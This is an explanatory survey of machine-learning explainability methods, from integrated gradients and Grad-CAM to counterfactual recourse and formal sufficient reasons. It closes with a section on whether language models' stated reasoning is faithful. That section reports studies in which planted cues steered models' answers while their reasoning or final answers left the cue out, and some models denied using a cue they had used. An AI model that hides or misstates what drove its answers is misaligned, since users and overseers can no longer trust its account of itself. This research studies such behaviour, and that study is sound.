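The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that completeness lets readers interpret each attribution as a portion of the change in output. Integrated gradients also handles saturation. In the flat example above, the slope is 1 for the first half of the route from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half, so the average slope is ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives x an attribution of 1, which is the entire change in output.

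Software approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps, and completeness provides a way to check the approximation. If the software takes the slope at the end of each of ten steps, the loan attributions add up to −63 instead of −60. With a hundred steps, they add up to −60.3. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the error within 5%, though a translation network needed up to 1,000.

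The figures in the table match the Shapley values for the same two reference applicants. Each Shapley order is also a route from the reference point to the case, changing one mark fully before starting on the next. Shapley's rule averages all such routes, while integrated gradients follows the straight line. The two methods agree here because the joint term multiplies M by D, but they can disagree. If a model outputs the smaller of two numbers and the inputs go from (0, 0) to (1, 3), integrated gradients credits the first number with the whole change, because it is the smaller one all along the route. Shapley's rule gives each number half. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer. They proved that the straight line is the only single route that always treats interchangeable inputs alike, but their more practical argument is that integrated gradients needs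 less computation. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, far too many for an exact Shapley calculation.

A weakness of integrated gradients, which Shapley values don't share, is that it depends on what the model does between real cases. Suppose the lender's formula multiplied M by D² instead of D. All eight kinds of applicant would keep their scores, since 1² is 1 and 0² is 0. But the attributions would change to −10, −30 and −20, so debt would be blamed a third more because of scores for half-missed payments, which no applicant can have. The objection is weaker for images, because a half-darkened photograph is at least a possible photograph.

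For images, the usual reference point is a black picture. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference point that scores near zero and contains no signal. However, a pixel that is already black is the same in the image and the reference, so its attribution is zero. Smilkov and colleagues point out the same consequence for maps multiplied by pixel values: if a classifier correctly recognises a black ball on a white background, the map will never highlight the ball. Debt gets 0 in the last row of the table for the same reason.

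The method has been most convincing as a tool for engineers. In a network that sorted questions by the type of answer they called for, it showed that the word "charles" counted towards classifying a question as yes/no. In a chemistry network, atoms with different neighbours received identical attributions, which led Sundararajan and colleagues to find a flaw in the network's design.

### Grad-CAM

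In a photograph of a cat and a dog, some pixel-level maps look almost the same whichever animal they are supposed to explain. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided this by working near the end of the network instead of at the pixels. Their method applies to convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors across an image. Each detector produces a feature map, a grid that records how strongly its pattern appears at each position. For a chosen class c, Grad-CAM

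1. calculates the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of every feature map in the last convolutional layer;
2. averages these gradients over each map k, which gives the map a single weight, α_k;
3. adds the maps together, each multiplied by its weight; and
4. sets negative totals to zero.

In one line, with A^k for the k-th feature map:

Heat map = ReLU( Σ α_k A^k )

Suppose one feature map responds to pointed ears and has weight 2 for "cat", while another responds to collars and has weight −1. A cell where their values are 3 and 1 gets 5. A cell where their values are 0 and 4 gets −4, which is changed to 0, so the cell stays dark. Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen class when negative values were kept.

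The result is coarse. In the networks they used, the last layer had a grid of only 14 by 14 cells, which the software stretches to cover the image. The map can show that the cat's region raised the score for "cat" but not whether its stripes or its outline did. (The loan model has no grid of positions, so Grad-CAM cannot be applied to it.)

### Heat maps against radiologists

Chest X-rays are a good test for heat maps because radiologists can mark where a disease is visible. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes the best-known comparison, published in 2022 by a team led by Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta. The team tested seven heat-map methods on ten conditions. Two radiologists outlined the diseased regions, and three others marked the same images as a human benchmark. The heat maps matched the outlines less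 closely than the benchmark did.

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) repeated the comparison on 520 findings from that benchmark. They trained two classifiers, a convolutional network and a transformer, on X-rays from one American hospital. A heat map counted as a hit if its brightest point fell inside the radiologists' outline. Grad-CAM's hit rate was 57.5% for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. Results varied widely by condition. For the convolutional network, the hit rate was 96.4% for enlarged hearts at the original hospital and 5.3% for thickening of the lung's lining at two hospitals in Hanoi.

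A hit rate can mislead because some diseases are nearly always in the same place. In *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, Qiu (2026) drew a box around the bright region of each heat map and compared it with a box of the same size placed elsewhere, such as the centre of the image. For enlarged hearts, a box in a fixed position met a lenient standard of overlap every time. Of the other seven conditions in one dataset, Grad-CAM reliably beat the misplaced boxes on only two to four, depending on the network and the measure of overlap. On the radiologists' benchmark, it beat them on two of eight conditions by one measure and three of ten by another. Radiologists beat misplaced versions of their own boxes on four to seven conditions out of seven or eight, so the test was difficult but possible to pass.

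Developers have reported better figures for their own systems. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026), which covers a system built for hospitals in Thailand, reports that heat maps located 77.9% of lesions in 4,549 annotated cases, with about 0.6 wrong regions per image. The heat maps did worst on collapsed lungs, at 63.6%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the hit rates above because the data and scoring rules differ. Qiu found that routine choices, such as how bright a pixel must be to count, can change a score by more than most reported differences between methods.

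Even a heat map that highlights the right place may be a poor guide to whether the diagnosis is correct. Chapagai and colleagues measured how far each map concentrated on the chest and found that this mostly did not separate the classifier's true alarms from its false ones. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's alarms were false. Keeping the half in which the network was most confident reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most chest-centred maps reduced it only to 50.3%. At the original hospital, selecting by heat map was slightly worse than keeping every alarm. The maps probably help so little because confident false alarms come from strong apparent evidence of disease, which is also in the chest. The study tested only one way of summarising a map and did not examine how radiologists would use the maps.

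*Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar gap in a radiology model that answers questions. The region the model drew on most was correct in 90.2% of chest X-ray cases, but its answers were correct in only 61.2%, so in at least 29% of cases it drew on the right region and still answered incorrectly. The developers take this as evidence that the maps reflect what the model used and were not made up to fit the answer. That may be so, but a doctor who took a well-placed map as a sign of a correct answer would often be misled.

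Qiu's own method shows the opposite danger, that a map can look better but be less faithful to the classifier. It multiplies the classifier's map by a second one from a network trained without diagnoses. The combined map overlapped better with the radiologists' boxes in the main comparison. But when Qiu covered parts of the image and recorded how the classifier's score changed, the combined map matched those changes less well than the two standard maps did. An alternative is to build a classifier that needs no separate map. *MedicalPatchNet* describes one that works patch by patch. On the ten benchmark conditions, it ranked sick patients above healthy ones almost as well as a standard network did (0.907 against 0.908, where 1 is perfect).

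### Testing for a concept

A heat map shows which pixels in one image influenced the network, but not what the network responded to in them. Someone who wants to know whether ears matter for recognising cats in general would have to inspect maps one by one. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which measures how a concept chosen by the user affects the network's predictions for a whole class.

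To test whether stripes matter for "zebra", the user collects pictures of striped things and some random pictures. The network processes both sets, and the software records the values of the neurons in one layer. It then trains a simple linear classifier to separate the two sets of values. The direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the striped set, is the concept vector v. For each zebra picture x, the sensitivity to stripes is the slope of the zebra score in that direction:

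S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) stands for the layer's values, and h is the rest of the network, which turns those values into the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive.

Random pictures also produce a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random sets, and reject the concept if its scores are not consistently different from 0.5. Users can also check a direction by seeing which pictures are most similar to it. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to the "CEO" direction, the top three were pinstripes.

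The loan model has no hidden layer, so its three marks must serve as the concepts. The output is the number of points an applicant loses, and the class is the three kinds of applicant the lender refuses. All of them have a missed payment, so more debt would increase the points each one loses, and debt gets a TCAV score of 1. One of the three kinds has no debt, but the score measures what the output is sensitive to, whether or not the concept is present in the case. The short time in the job also gets 1, although it takes off 10 points and debt takes off 30, because only the sign of each slope counts. Kim and colleagues mention that a different measure could take the size into account.

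### Tracing an output to its training data

To find out whether a refusal stems from an error in their records, the lender's engineers need to know which past borrowers affected the applicant's score. Heat maps and concept scores don't show this. The direct way to find out is to remove a borrower from the training data, retrain the model and compare the outputs.

Suppose the lender had scored applicants with all three marks by looking up ten past borrowers like them. Two of the ten repaid, so the score is 20. Removing one of the eight who defaulted would raise it to 22.2 (2 out of 9), while removing one of the two who repaid would lower it to 11.1 (1 out of 9). Each repayer therefore influenced the applicant's score about four times as much as each defaulter. If one default turned out to be a clerical error, correcting it would raise her score to 30, but the lender would still refuse her.

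Retraining a large network once for every training example would cost far too much. Influence functions, a technique from statistics that Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, estimate the result without retraining. The estimated change in output F(x) from removing example z is

(1/n) · ∇F(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where n is the number of training examples. The last factor, the gradient of the error on z, measures how strongly that example pulls on the model's weights. H contains the second derivatives of the average training error, and its inverse converts the pull into a shift in the weights. The first gradient converts that shift into a change in the output. For the ten borrowers, with squared error, the formula gives +2 for removing a defaulter and −8 for removing a repayer, close to the exact +2.2 and −8.9. The estimate assumes that the weights shift only slightly and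 that training had settled at a minimum of the error, and large networks often violate the second condition.

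## Counterfactuals, recourse and formal sufficient reasons

An attribution shows the refused applicant how much each factor counted against her, but not which changes would have got her the loan. A counterfactual explanation identifies such a change, for example: "If you had not missed a payment, we would have approved you." Researchers who work with formal logic instead look for the facts that guaranteed the refusal. They can derive explanations of this kind from counterfactual ones, and vice versa.

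### The closest case with a different outcome

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining an automated decision by the smallest change to the input that would have led to a different output. They leave the trained model as it is and look for a new input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

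where f is the model, x the original case, y′ the wanted output and d a measure of distance. The squared term penalises outputs that miss y′, and d penalises inputs that are far from the original. The software solves for x′, raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to y′. The search can get stuck on an answer that is only the best in its neighbourhood, so Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points.

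Counterfactuals avoid a weakness of surrogates because the lender can confirm that they are true of the model's behaviour, by running the model on the changed input and checking that the decision is different. The applicant also doesn't need to understand the model to use a counterfactual. (In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice mentioned this kind of information as one possible way to explain an automated credit assessment.) But a counterfactual describes only one alternative, and which one depends on d.

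Wachter and colleagues showed this with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their entrance exam score and their race. They asked what would have to change for a student's prediction to be exactly average. For one student with a below-average prediction, the answer depended heavily on the distance measure.

| Distance measure | Grade average (actually 2.7) | Exam score (actually 18.3) |
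|---|---|---|
| Squared differences | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared differences, scaled by standard deviation | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute differences, scaled by median absolute deviation | 2.7 | 34.9 |

Plain squared differences treat one grade point like one exam point. Grades vary over a much narrower range, so the search arrived at an impossible grade average. Wachter and colleagues recommend the measure in the last row:

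d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median distance between people's values for feature k and the median value. Dividing by it makes a change of a given size count for less in features that vary widely. Adding up absolute differences tends to concentrate the change in a few features, which keeps the explanation short.

Wachter and colleagues listed results for five students. For both Black students, the counterfactual also changed their race to white, which is evidence that the network's prediction depended on race. For the three white students, it did not change race, although the same network had made their predictions. A counterfactual that leaves a feature unchanged is therefore no evidence that the model ignores that feature.

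For photographs, the nearest counterfactual is often useless because the same search tends to find a picture that looks identical to the original but that the network classifies differently. Such a picture is not quite a realistic image, and Wachter and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual must describe a possible case as well as a near one.

In the loan model, suppose each changed mark counts as a distance of 1. The MAD would not work here because, for a yes/no feature, it is zero unless exactly half the applicants have the mark. Removing the missed payment raises the applicant's score from 20 to 70. Removing only the short time in the job raises it to 30, and removing only the debt raises it to 50, so neither is enough. Removing both raises it to 60. The sets that reverse the refusal with no unnecessary changes are therefore {M} and {J, D}.

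By this count {M} is nearer, at a distance of 1, compared with 2 for {J, D}. If the lender treated a missed payment as three times as hard to change as the other marks, {J, D} would be nearer.

### Offering several counterfactuals

Wachter and colleagues suggested giving people several counterfactuals, since a single one may name only things they can't change. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, built this into the search. Their method, DiCE, looks for k counterfactuals c₁ to cₖ at once by minimising

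(1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

The first two terms serve the same purpose as in the original objective. K is a matrix of similarities, with entries 1 / (1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ)), and its determinant is larger when the counterfactuals differ more from one another. For two counterfactuals, the determinant is 1 − s², where s is their similarity.

Suppose DiCE is choosing between two pairs of counterfactuals for the refused applicant. In the first pair, one counterfactual removes M and the other removes J and D. In the second, one removes M and the other removes M and J. Both pairs have a total distance of 3 from the applicant. The counterfactuals in the first pair differ from each other in all three features, so their similarity is 1/4 and the determinant is 15/16. Those in the second pair differ only in J, so their similarity is 1/2 and the determinant is 3/4. DiCE chooses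 the first pair because its determinant is larger. That pair is also more useful to the applicant, because the second pair's longer suggestion only adds removing J to the shorter one.

Mothilal and colleagues also changed the penalty for missing the wanted output. If the lender set y′ to 55, the approval threshold, the original squared penalty would lead the search to remove only her debt. That takes one change instead of two, and the resulting score of 50 is as close to 55 as the 60 she would get by removing both J and D, but the lender would still refuse her. DiCE's penalty is largest when the output is on the wrong side of the threshold and falls to zero once the output is safely past it.

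Users can tell DiCE which features may change and within what range. Mothilal and colleagues also tested how much the counterfactuals reveal about the model's local behaviour. A very simple classifier trained only on the counterfactuals predicted the model's outputs near the original case about as accurately as LIME did.

People can still read too much into counterfactuals. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without training in machine learning, and seven assumed that the features in the smallest counterfactual had mattered most to the original prediction. The loan applicant might likewise conclude from {M} that her debt had not mattered.

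### Changes the applicant can make

{M} has a more basic problem as advice, which is that the missed payment is in the past. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as the ability to change a model's decision by altering features that a person can act on. For models that add up weighted features, they look for the action a that solves

min cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approval and a ∈ A(x)

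A(x) contains only feasible actions, so it can include gaining a doctorate but not losing one or getting younger. Ustun and colleagues express the problem as an integer program, a standard type of optimisation problem that existing software can solve quickly. In their experiments, the software took less than a tenth of a second to find the easiest action or prove that none exists. The proof matters because an ordinary search that finds no action may have missed one.

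The refused applicant's only recourse is {J, D}, which means staying in her job and paying off her debt. If the lender raised the threshold from 55 to 65, she would have no recourse, because anyone with a missed payment can score at most 60. The formula would be just as transparent. Ustun and colleagues stress that even simple, readable models can leave people without recourse.

Attributions do not show whether a person has recourse. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) describe a person whom a credit model turned down. Of the four features with the largest SHAP scores, the person couldn't change some, such as age, and no change to the others would have won approval. Two lower-ranked features, monthly income and multiple credit lines, could have changed the outcome. Cheon and colleagues call such explanations "reasons without recourse".

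Cheon and colleagues propose ranking features by responsiveness instead, meaning the share of feasible changes to a feature alone that lead to approval. This would not help the loan applicant. She can't change M, and changing only J or only D wouldn't get her approved, so every responsiveness score is zero even though she has recourse. They acknowledge that a person with all zeros may still be able to get approved by changing several features together, and they suggest warning people about this. There is disagreement about whether an explanation must be actionable to be sufficient.

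### Acting on one feature changes others

Suppose the applicant takes a better-paid job to pay off her debt faster. The debt disappears, but she has been in the new job only a short time, so she scores 50 and the lender refuses her again. A counterfactual specifies the feature values she needs, but working out how she can reach them requires knowing how her features affect one another.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, show that ignoring these effects can also make advice needlessly demanding. In their example, a bank grants a loan if salary + 5 × savings is at least $225,000. An applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in savings, which gives $200,000. If nothing else changed, he would need a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so a raise would increase his savings too. Karimi and colleagues calculate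 the effect in three steps:

1. Work out what is particular to this person. A salary of $75,000 accounts for $22,500 of his savings, so the other $2,500 comes from elsewhere.
2. Make the change. His salary becomes $85,000.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on it. His savings become 0.3 × $85,000 + $2,500 = $28,000.

His total is now $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, exactly enough, so a raise of $10,000 is sufficient where he had seemed to need $25,000. In a test on German credit data, Karimi and colleagues compared their method with older advice that ignored such effects. For 50 people the model had rated as risky, following the older advice took on average 39% more effort with one type of model and 65% more with another.

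The calculation distinguishes features a person can act on, such as a bank balance, from those that change only as a result of something else, such as a credit score. It also requires a causal model, a set of equations for how each feature depends on the others. Wachter and colleagues deliberately avoided causal models, arguing that accurate ones are very hard to build and to explain to the public, and that people can use counterfactuals to check their records for errors without them. Their point about checking records is fair, but it does not help someone who wants to know what to do next.

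In practice nobody has the true equations. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) proves that without them recourse generally cannot be guaranteed, however much data there is, unless the features a person acts on affect no other features. The proof uses two causal models that make the same predictions about everything anyone could observe, even in a randomised experiment, but different predictions about what would have happened to a particular individual. The paper proposes two methods that aim for a high probability of success instead. One averages over many plausible sets of equations, and the other uses the average effect of an action on similar people. Both still require a diagram of which features affect which.

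### When the model changes before the applicant does

Paying off a debt can take years, and lenders update their models in the meantime. To test whether recourse still works after an update, Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, trained a model and generated recourse for the people it had turned down. They then trained a second model of the same type on newer or corrected data and counted how many of the recommended changes it would still reject.

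The share of recourse that failed after a model update ranged from none to all. When bail decisions from 1978 were replaced with decisions from 1980, counterfactuals in the style of Wachter and colleagues almost always remained valid for a random forest, but 98% failed for logistic regression and 100% for a support vector machine. After a correction to a German credit dataset, 96% of the recourse generated with a causal model failed for a random forest. Accuracy was often similar before and after the update, so bad models do not explain the high failure rates.

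Rawal and colleagues also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that recourse requiring less effort is more likely to fail. The easiest change usually takes a person only just past the threshold, where a small shift in the model is enough to undo it. The loan applicant who follows {J, D} ends up five points above the threshold, so if it rose to 65 while she was paying off her debt, she would still be refused.

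Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, respond by looking for recourse that would survive a range of possible changes to the model, and they prove that the extra effort required of the applicant is limited. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, show that recourse can fail even if the model stays the same, because inflation and other trends change people's circumstances while they act. Where places are limited, as in university admissions, applicants may also do everything asked of them and lose out to others who improved more. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) tries to plan for this case.

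Advice can also stop working because people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary employer whose model has learned that good programmers are active on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Rejected applicants are told to be more active, and some use software that posts to the site automatically every day. The next version of the model learns that activity no longer indicates skill, and rejects these applicants again. A degree in software engineering would probably still help, because it makes people better programmers.

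König and colleagues tested this on simulated data and on a model of college admissions. In the admissions test, the acceptance rate of applicants who had followed standard counterfactual advice dropped by nearly 80% once the model had learned from their behaviour. Applicants who were advised to change only causes of good performance were accepted as often as before. König and colleagues had deliberately made superficial changes easier than real improvements, so the result shows how severe the problem can be but doesn't measure how common it is. They advise institutions to recommend only changes that make the applicant better qualified. A lender could also promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, but it would then have to make some loans that its new model would reject.

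### Reasons that guarantee the decision

A sufficient reason, as defined at the start, guarantees the decision. In symbols, a set of features S is sufficient for the output f(x) if

for every input z: if z agrees with x on S, then f(z) = f(x)

and it is a sufficient reason if no smaller part of S has this property. The computer scientists Adnan Darwiche and João Marques-Silva developed much of the theory with their colleagues. Marques-Silva's group calls sufficient reasons "abductive explanations".

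To find one, researchers use a solver, a program that determines whether a set of conditions can all hold at once. The basic procedure is short:

1. Fix every feature at the applicant's value.
2. Free one feature, and let the solver look for an input that matches all the fixed features but gets a different decision.
3. If no such input exists, leave the feature free. If one does, fix the feature again.
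4. Do the same for each remaining feature. Those still fixed at the end form a sufficient reason.

Suppose the software frees J first for the refused applicant. M and D together are enough for a refusal, so J stays free. If the software then frees M, the solver finds an applicant with only high debt, whom the lender approves, so M must stay fixed. Freeing D instead allows an applicant with only a missed payment, whom the lender also approves, so D must stay fixed as well. The result is {M, D}. Starting with D would have given {M, J}. These are the only two sufficient reasons, and which one the applicant receives depends on the order in which the software tries the features.

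Every sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every set of changes that reverses the decision.

| Smallest set of changes | Shared with {M, J} | Shared with {M, D} |
|---|---|---|
| {M} | M | M |
| {J, D} | J | D |

This is true of any model, because if a set of changes left some sufficient reason untouched, that reason would still guarantee the refusal. A complete list of one kind is therefore enough to work out the other. The smallest sets that share a feature with both {M} and {J, D} are {M, J} and {M, D}, and the smallest sets that share a feature with both of those are {M} and {J, D}. Changing a feature that appears in every sufficient reason, as the missed payment does, would reverse the decision on its own.

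The lender therefore has four correct explanations, and neither logic nor the model determines which one to give. If the applicant hears only {M}, she learns nothing she can act on. If she hears {M, D}, she may pay off the debt and reapply too early. {J, D} is the most useful to her, but an auditor would learn from it only that those two changes together would have been enough. A lender that did not want her to reapply could give {M} without saying anything false.

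### How far exact methods reach

The guarantee in a sufficient reason covers every possible input, so proving it takes a lot of computation. The procedure above needs one query per feature, and with known methods the time for a single query can grow exponentially with the size of a neural network. The result is minimal only in the sense that no feature can be dropped from it. Testing the features in a different order might have produced a shorter reason, so finding the shortest one is harder still.

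Explanations can be shorter if they only have to make the decision highly probable instead of guaranteeing it. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the lender refuses three out of four people with a missed payment. A user who accepts a 75% probability could therefore give the missed payment alone as the reason. Anchors, published in 2018 by the inventors of LIME, finds such rules by sampling, without a solver.

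The percentage depends on which applicants are assumed to be common. Adding a true fact to a relaxed reason can also weaken it, which can't happen with an exact reason. For example, the lender also refuses an applicant with a missed payment, a short time in the job and low debt. Her missed payment alone gives a 75% chance of refusal, but her missed payment and low debt together give only 50%. A search that drops one feature at a time can therefore stop too early and return a set that contains a smaller acceptable one.

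Solvers can look for counterfactuals too. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations* (2019) describes a method that finds the nearest one by solving a sequence of satisfiability problems, each of which checks whether any input within a given distance gets the wanted decision. Unlike gradient search, the method also works for decision trees and other models that have no useful gradient.

Exact methods for neural networks have advanced, but they still only work on networks far smaller than the largest systems. VeriX, a leading tool for images, makes one query per feature, so an image of 50 by 50 pixels needs 2,500 queries. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) tested it on images of handwritten digits up to that size, using a network with only two hidden layers of 50 neurons to limit time-outs. The paper's own method needs a single query, but it gives a different type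 of explanation and slows down more than VeriX as networks get deeper. VeriX also guarantees less than the definition above requires, because it lets the free pixels change only by a limited amount.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) reports explanations for networks with tens of millions of parameters, taking about an hour per image. Those networks had been trained to be easy to verify, and the method works only on networks built from ReLU units. *FAME* (2026) covers a ResNet, a common type of deep image network, on small colour photographs for which exact methods had become intractable. It calculates ranges that are certain to contain the network's outputs, rather than the exact outputs. The resulting reasons still guarantee the decision but may include unnecessary features, and *FAME* provides a way to measure how far they are from minimal. Leading language models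 are much larger and have a different architecture, so these guarantees are not yet available for them.

### The logical case against Shapley values

Marques-Silva and his colleague Xuanxiang Huang use sufficient reasons to attack Shapley values. They call a feature irrelevant to a decision if it appears in none of the decision's sufficient reasons. Because of the link described above, an irrelevant feature also appears in none of the smallest sets of changes that would reverse the decision. In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), they present a decision tree with four features in which the irrelevant one has the largest absolute Shapley value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for any number of yes/no features from four up, there is a model and a case in which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one.

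The loan model can produce the same result. One approved applicant has only a missed payment against her. The sole sufficient reason for her approval is that she has neither a short time in the job nor high debt, since anyone like that gets the loan whatever their payment record. Her missed payment is therefore irrelevant. In the comparison group, a quarter of people have a missed payment, half have a short time in the job and half have high debt, with each factor independent of the others. The lender approves 13 out of 16 people in this group, or 81%.

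In a third of the orders, the missed payment comes first and lowers the chance of approval from 13/16 to 1/4. In another third, it comes second and lowers the chance from 7/8 to 1/2. In the rest, it comes last and changes nothing. Its average effect is −5/16. The absence of each of the other two marks gets +1/4, so the missed payment has the largest absolute value even though it is irrelevant. Shapley's dummy axiom does not prevent this, because it requires a value of zero only for features that make no difference to any group.

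Marques-Silva and Huang write that an irrelevant feature plays no role in setting or changing the prediction. They therefore reject the argument that the negative number is reasonable because the missed payment counted against her and she got the loan in spite of it.

That claim seems too strong for the loan applicant. Her missed payment meant that either changing jobs or running up debt would have led to a refusal, when otherwise she could have done either and still got the loan. The Shapley value reflects this vulnerability, which the definition of relevance leaves out. A lender monitoring its risks would want to know about it, but the Shapley ranking would mislead someone who asks only what secured the approval.

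The proof shows that bad cases exist for some models, but not that they are common in practice. The ranking can also depend on the reference point. If all eight kinds of applicant were equally common, the missed payment, which is the irrelevant feature, would get −5/24 and the other two features +7/24 each, so the missed payment would rank last. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva counted how often, in real datasets, at least one irrelevant feature scored higher than at least one relevant one. They found such cases, but the Shapley values looked more trustworthy for a dataset called parity5+5, because most of its features were relevant and the only irrelevant one scored below several of them.

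## Language models that explain their own answers

The methods described so far all work on a model from outside. Users of a language model, a neural network trained to continue text, can also ask it why it gave an answer. The reply is in ordinary sentences and can express things that a list of attributions can't, such as "high debt matters only if you have also missed a payment". Users can also ask follow-up questions.

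Many language models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. The answer can depend on this text because the model processes its own earlier words as it writes. A self-explanation that the user requests after the answer cannot have caused that answer. Companies also use language models as narrators, to put into words the attributions that SHAP has calculated for another model, such as a credit scorer. Readers can check a narrator's text against the attributions, but they have no such record for checking a model's account of itself.

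A fluent explanation from a language model is not evidence that the model reached its answer that way. Language models learn from text that includes many explanations of why lenders refuse people. If a model refused an applicant and the lender asked why, it would probably mention her missed payment and her debt, whatever had produced the refusal. *From Plausible to Actionable*, a 2026 position paper, adds that the stated reasons may also come from a tendency to agree with the user, from fabrication or from bias. The same question can get a different answer and explanation on another run, so the paper warns against drawing conclusions from a single run.

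### Planting a cue

One way to catch an unfaithful explanation is to influence the answer deliberately:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, but add a cue that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours B.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the option the cue pointed to.
4. Check whether the stated reasons mention the cue.

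Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023. They attributed answers to authority figures, for example, or arranged the sample questions so that the correct answers followed a pattern. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), these cues systematically changed the models' answers on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but the models' written reasoning did not mention them. In 2025, Anthropic tried six kinds of cue on two reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. When a cue had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the cue tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models did not omit it for lack of space. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which models denied seeing a cue that they had used.

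Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. The cues changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of those cases. The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear relation to model size. The rate also varied with the type of cue.

| What the cue told the model | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
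| A Stanford professor believes this option is correct | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

These percentages depend heavily on how the test is designed and scored. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's study. Young suggests that the cues were more explicit, that the model may have been updated and that the new test counted more statements as acknowledgments. Scoring the same responses with a different procedure, which began with a keyword search, raised the rate for the professor cue from 53.9% to 97.3%. A model can mention the professor without admitting that the professor's opinion determined its answer.

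Many users never read the reasoning. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found references to the cue in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young calls this suppression, which seems too strong because the prompts asked for an answer, not a list of influences. But someone who saw only the final answer would usually not have learned about the cue.

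Newer models still leave things out of their stated reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. The researchers asked each model for a view on matters such as a county's vote on resettling refugees, and gave it information about the user's preferences. The information was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer the preference. It came either in the user's message or through a software tool. The researchers then checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user's preferences, which is a stricter standard than mentioning the information.

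All 15 models stated this decision less often when the preference came through a tool than when it was in the user's message, and less often when they had to infer it. The difference between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for one of the OLMo models. When models were instructed to name the source of every relevant piece of information, the gap in how often they tailored answers without saying so narrowed for seven models but widened for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because the models became less open about preferences in the user's message.

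Some of the unexplained matches may be coincidences, since an answer can agree with the user's politics without being tailored to them. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only cases where the model took no firm position without the cue. The results matter most for assistants that can read a person's emails or files, because the user may not know which emails or files influenced the answer.

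### Editing the reasoning

A cue test can show that the reasoning left something out, but not whether the model used the reasoning it wrote. To test that, researchers change the written reasoning and let the model continue from the changed text. Suppose a language model applies the lender's formula to the refused applicant and writes "80 − 10 − 20 − 30 = 20, which is below 55". The tester changes the result to 60. If the model now approves her, its answer depended on the written calculation. If it still refuses her, it may have reached its decision in some other way, or corrected the error.

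In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested whether Claude models' answers depended on their written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing it. According to Young, the degree of dependence varied substantially between tasks. Even when changing the reasoning changes the answer, the reasoning may leave out part of what caused the answer. For example, a professor's opinion could lead a model to write a biased argument and then give the professor's answer because of that argument.

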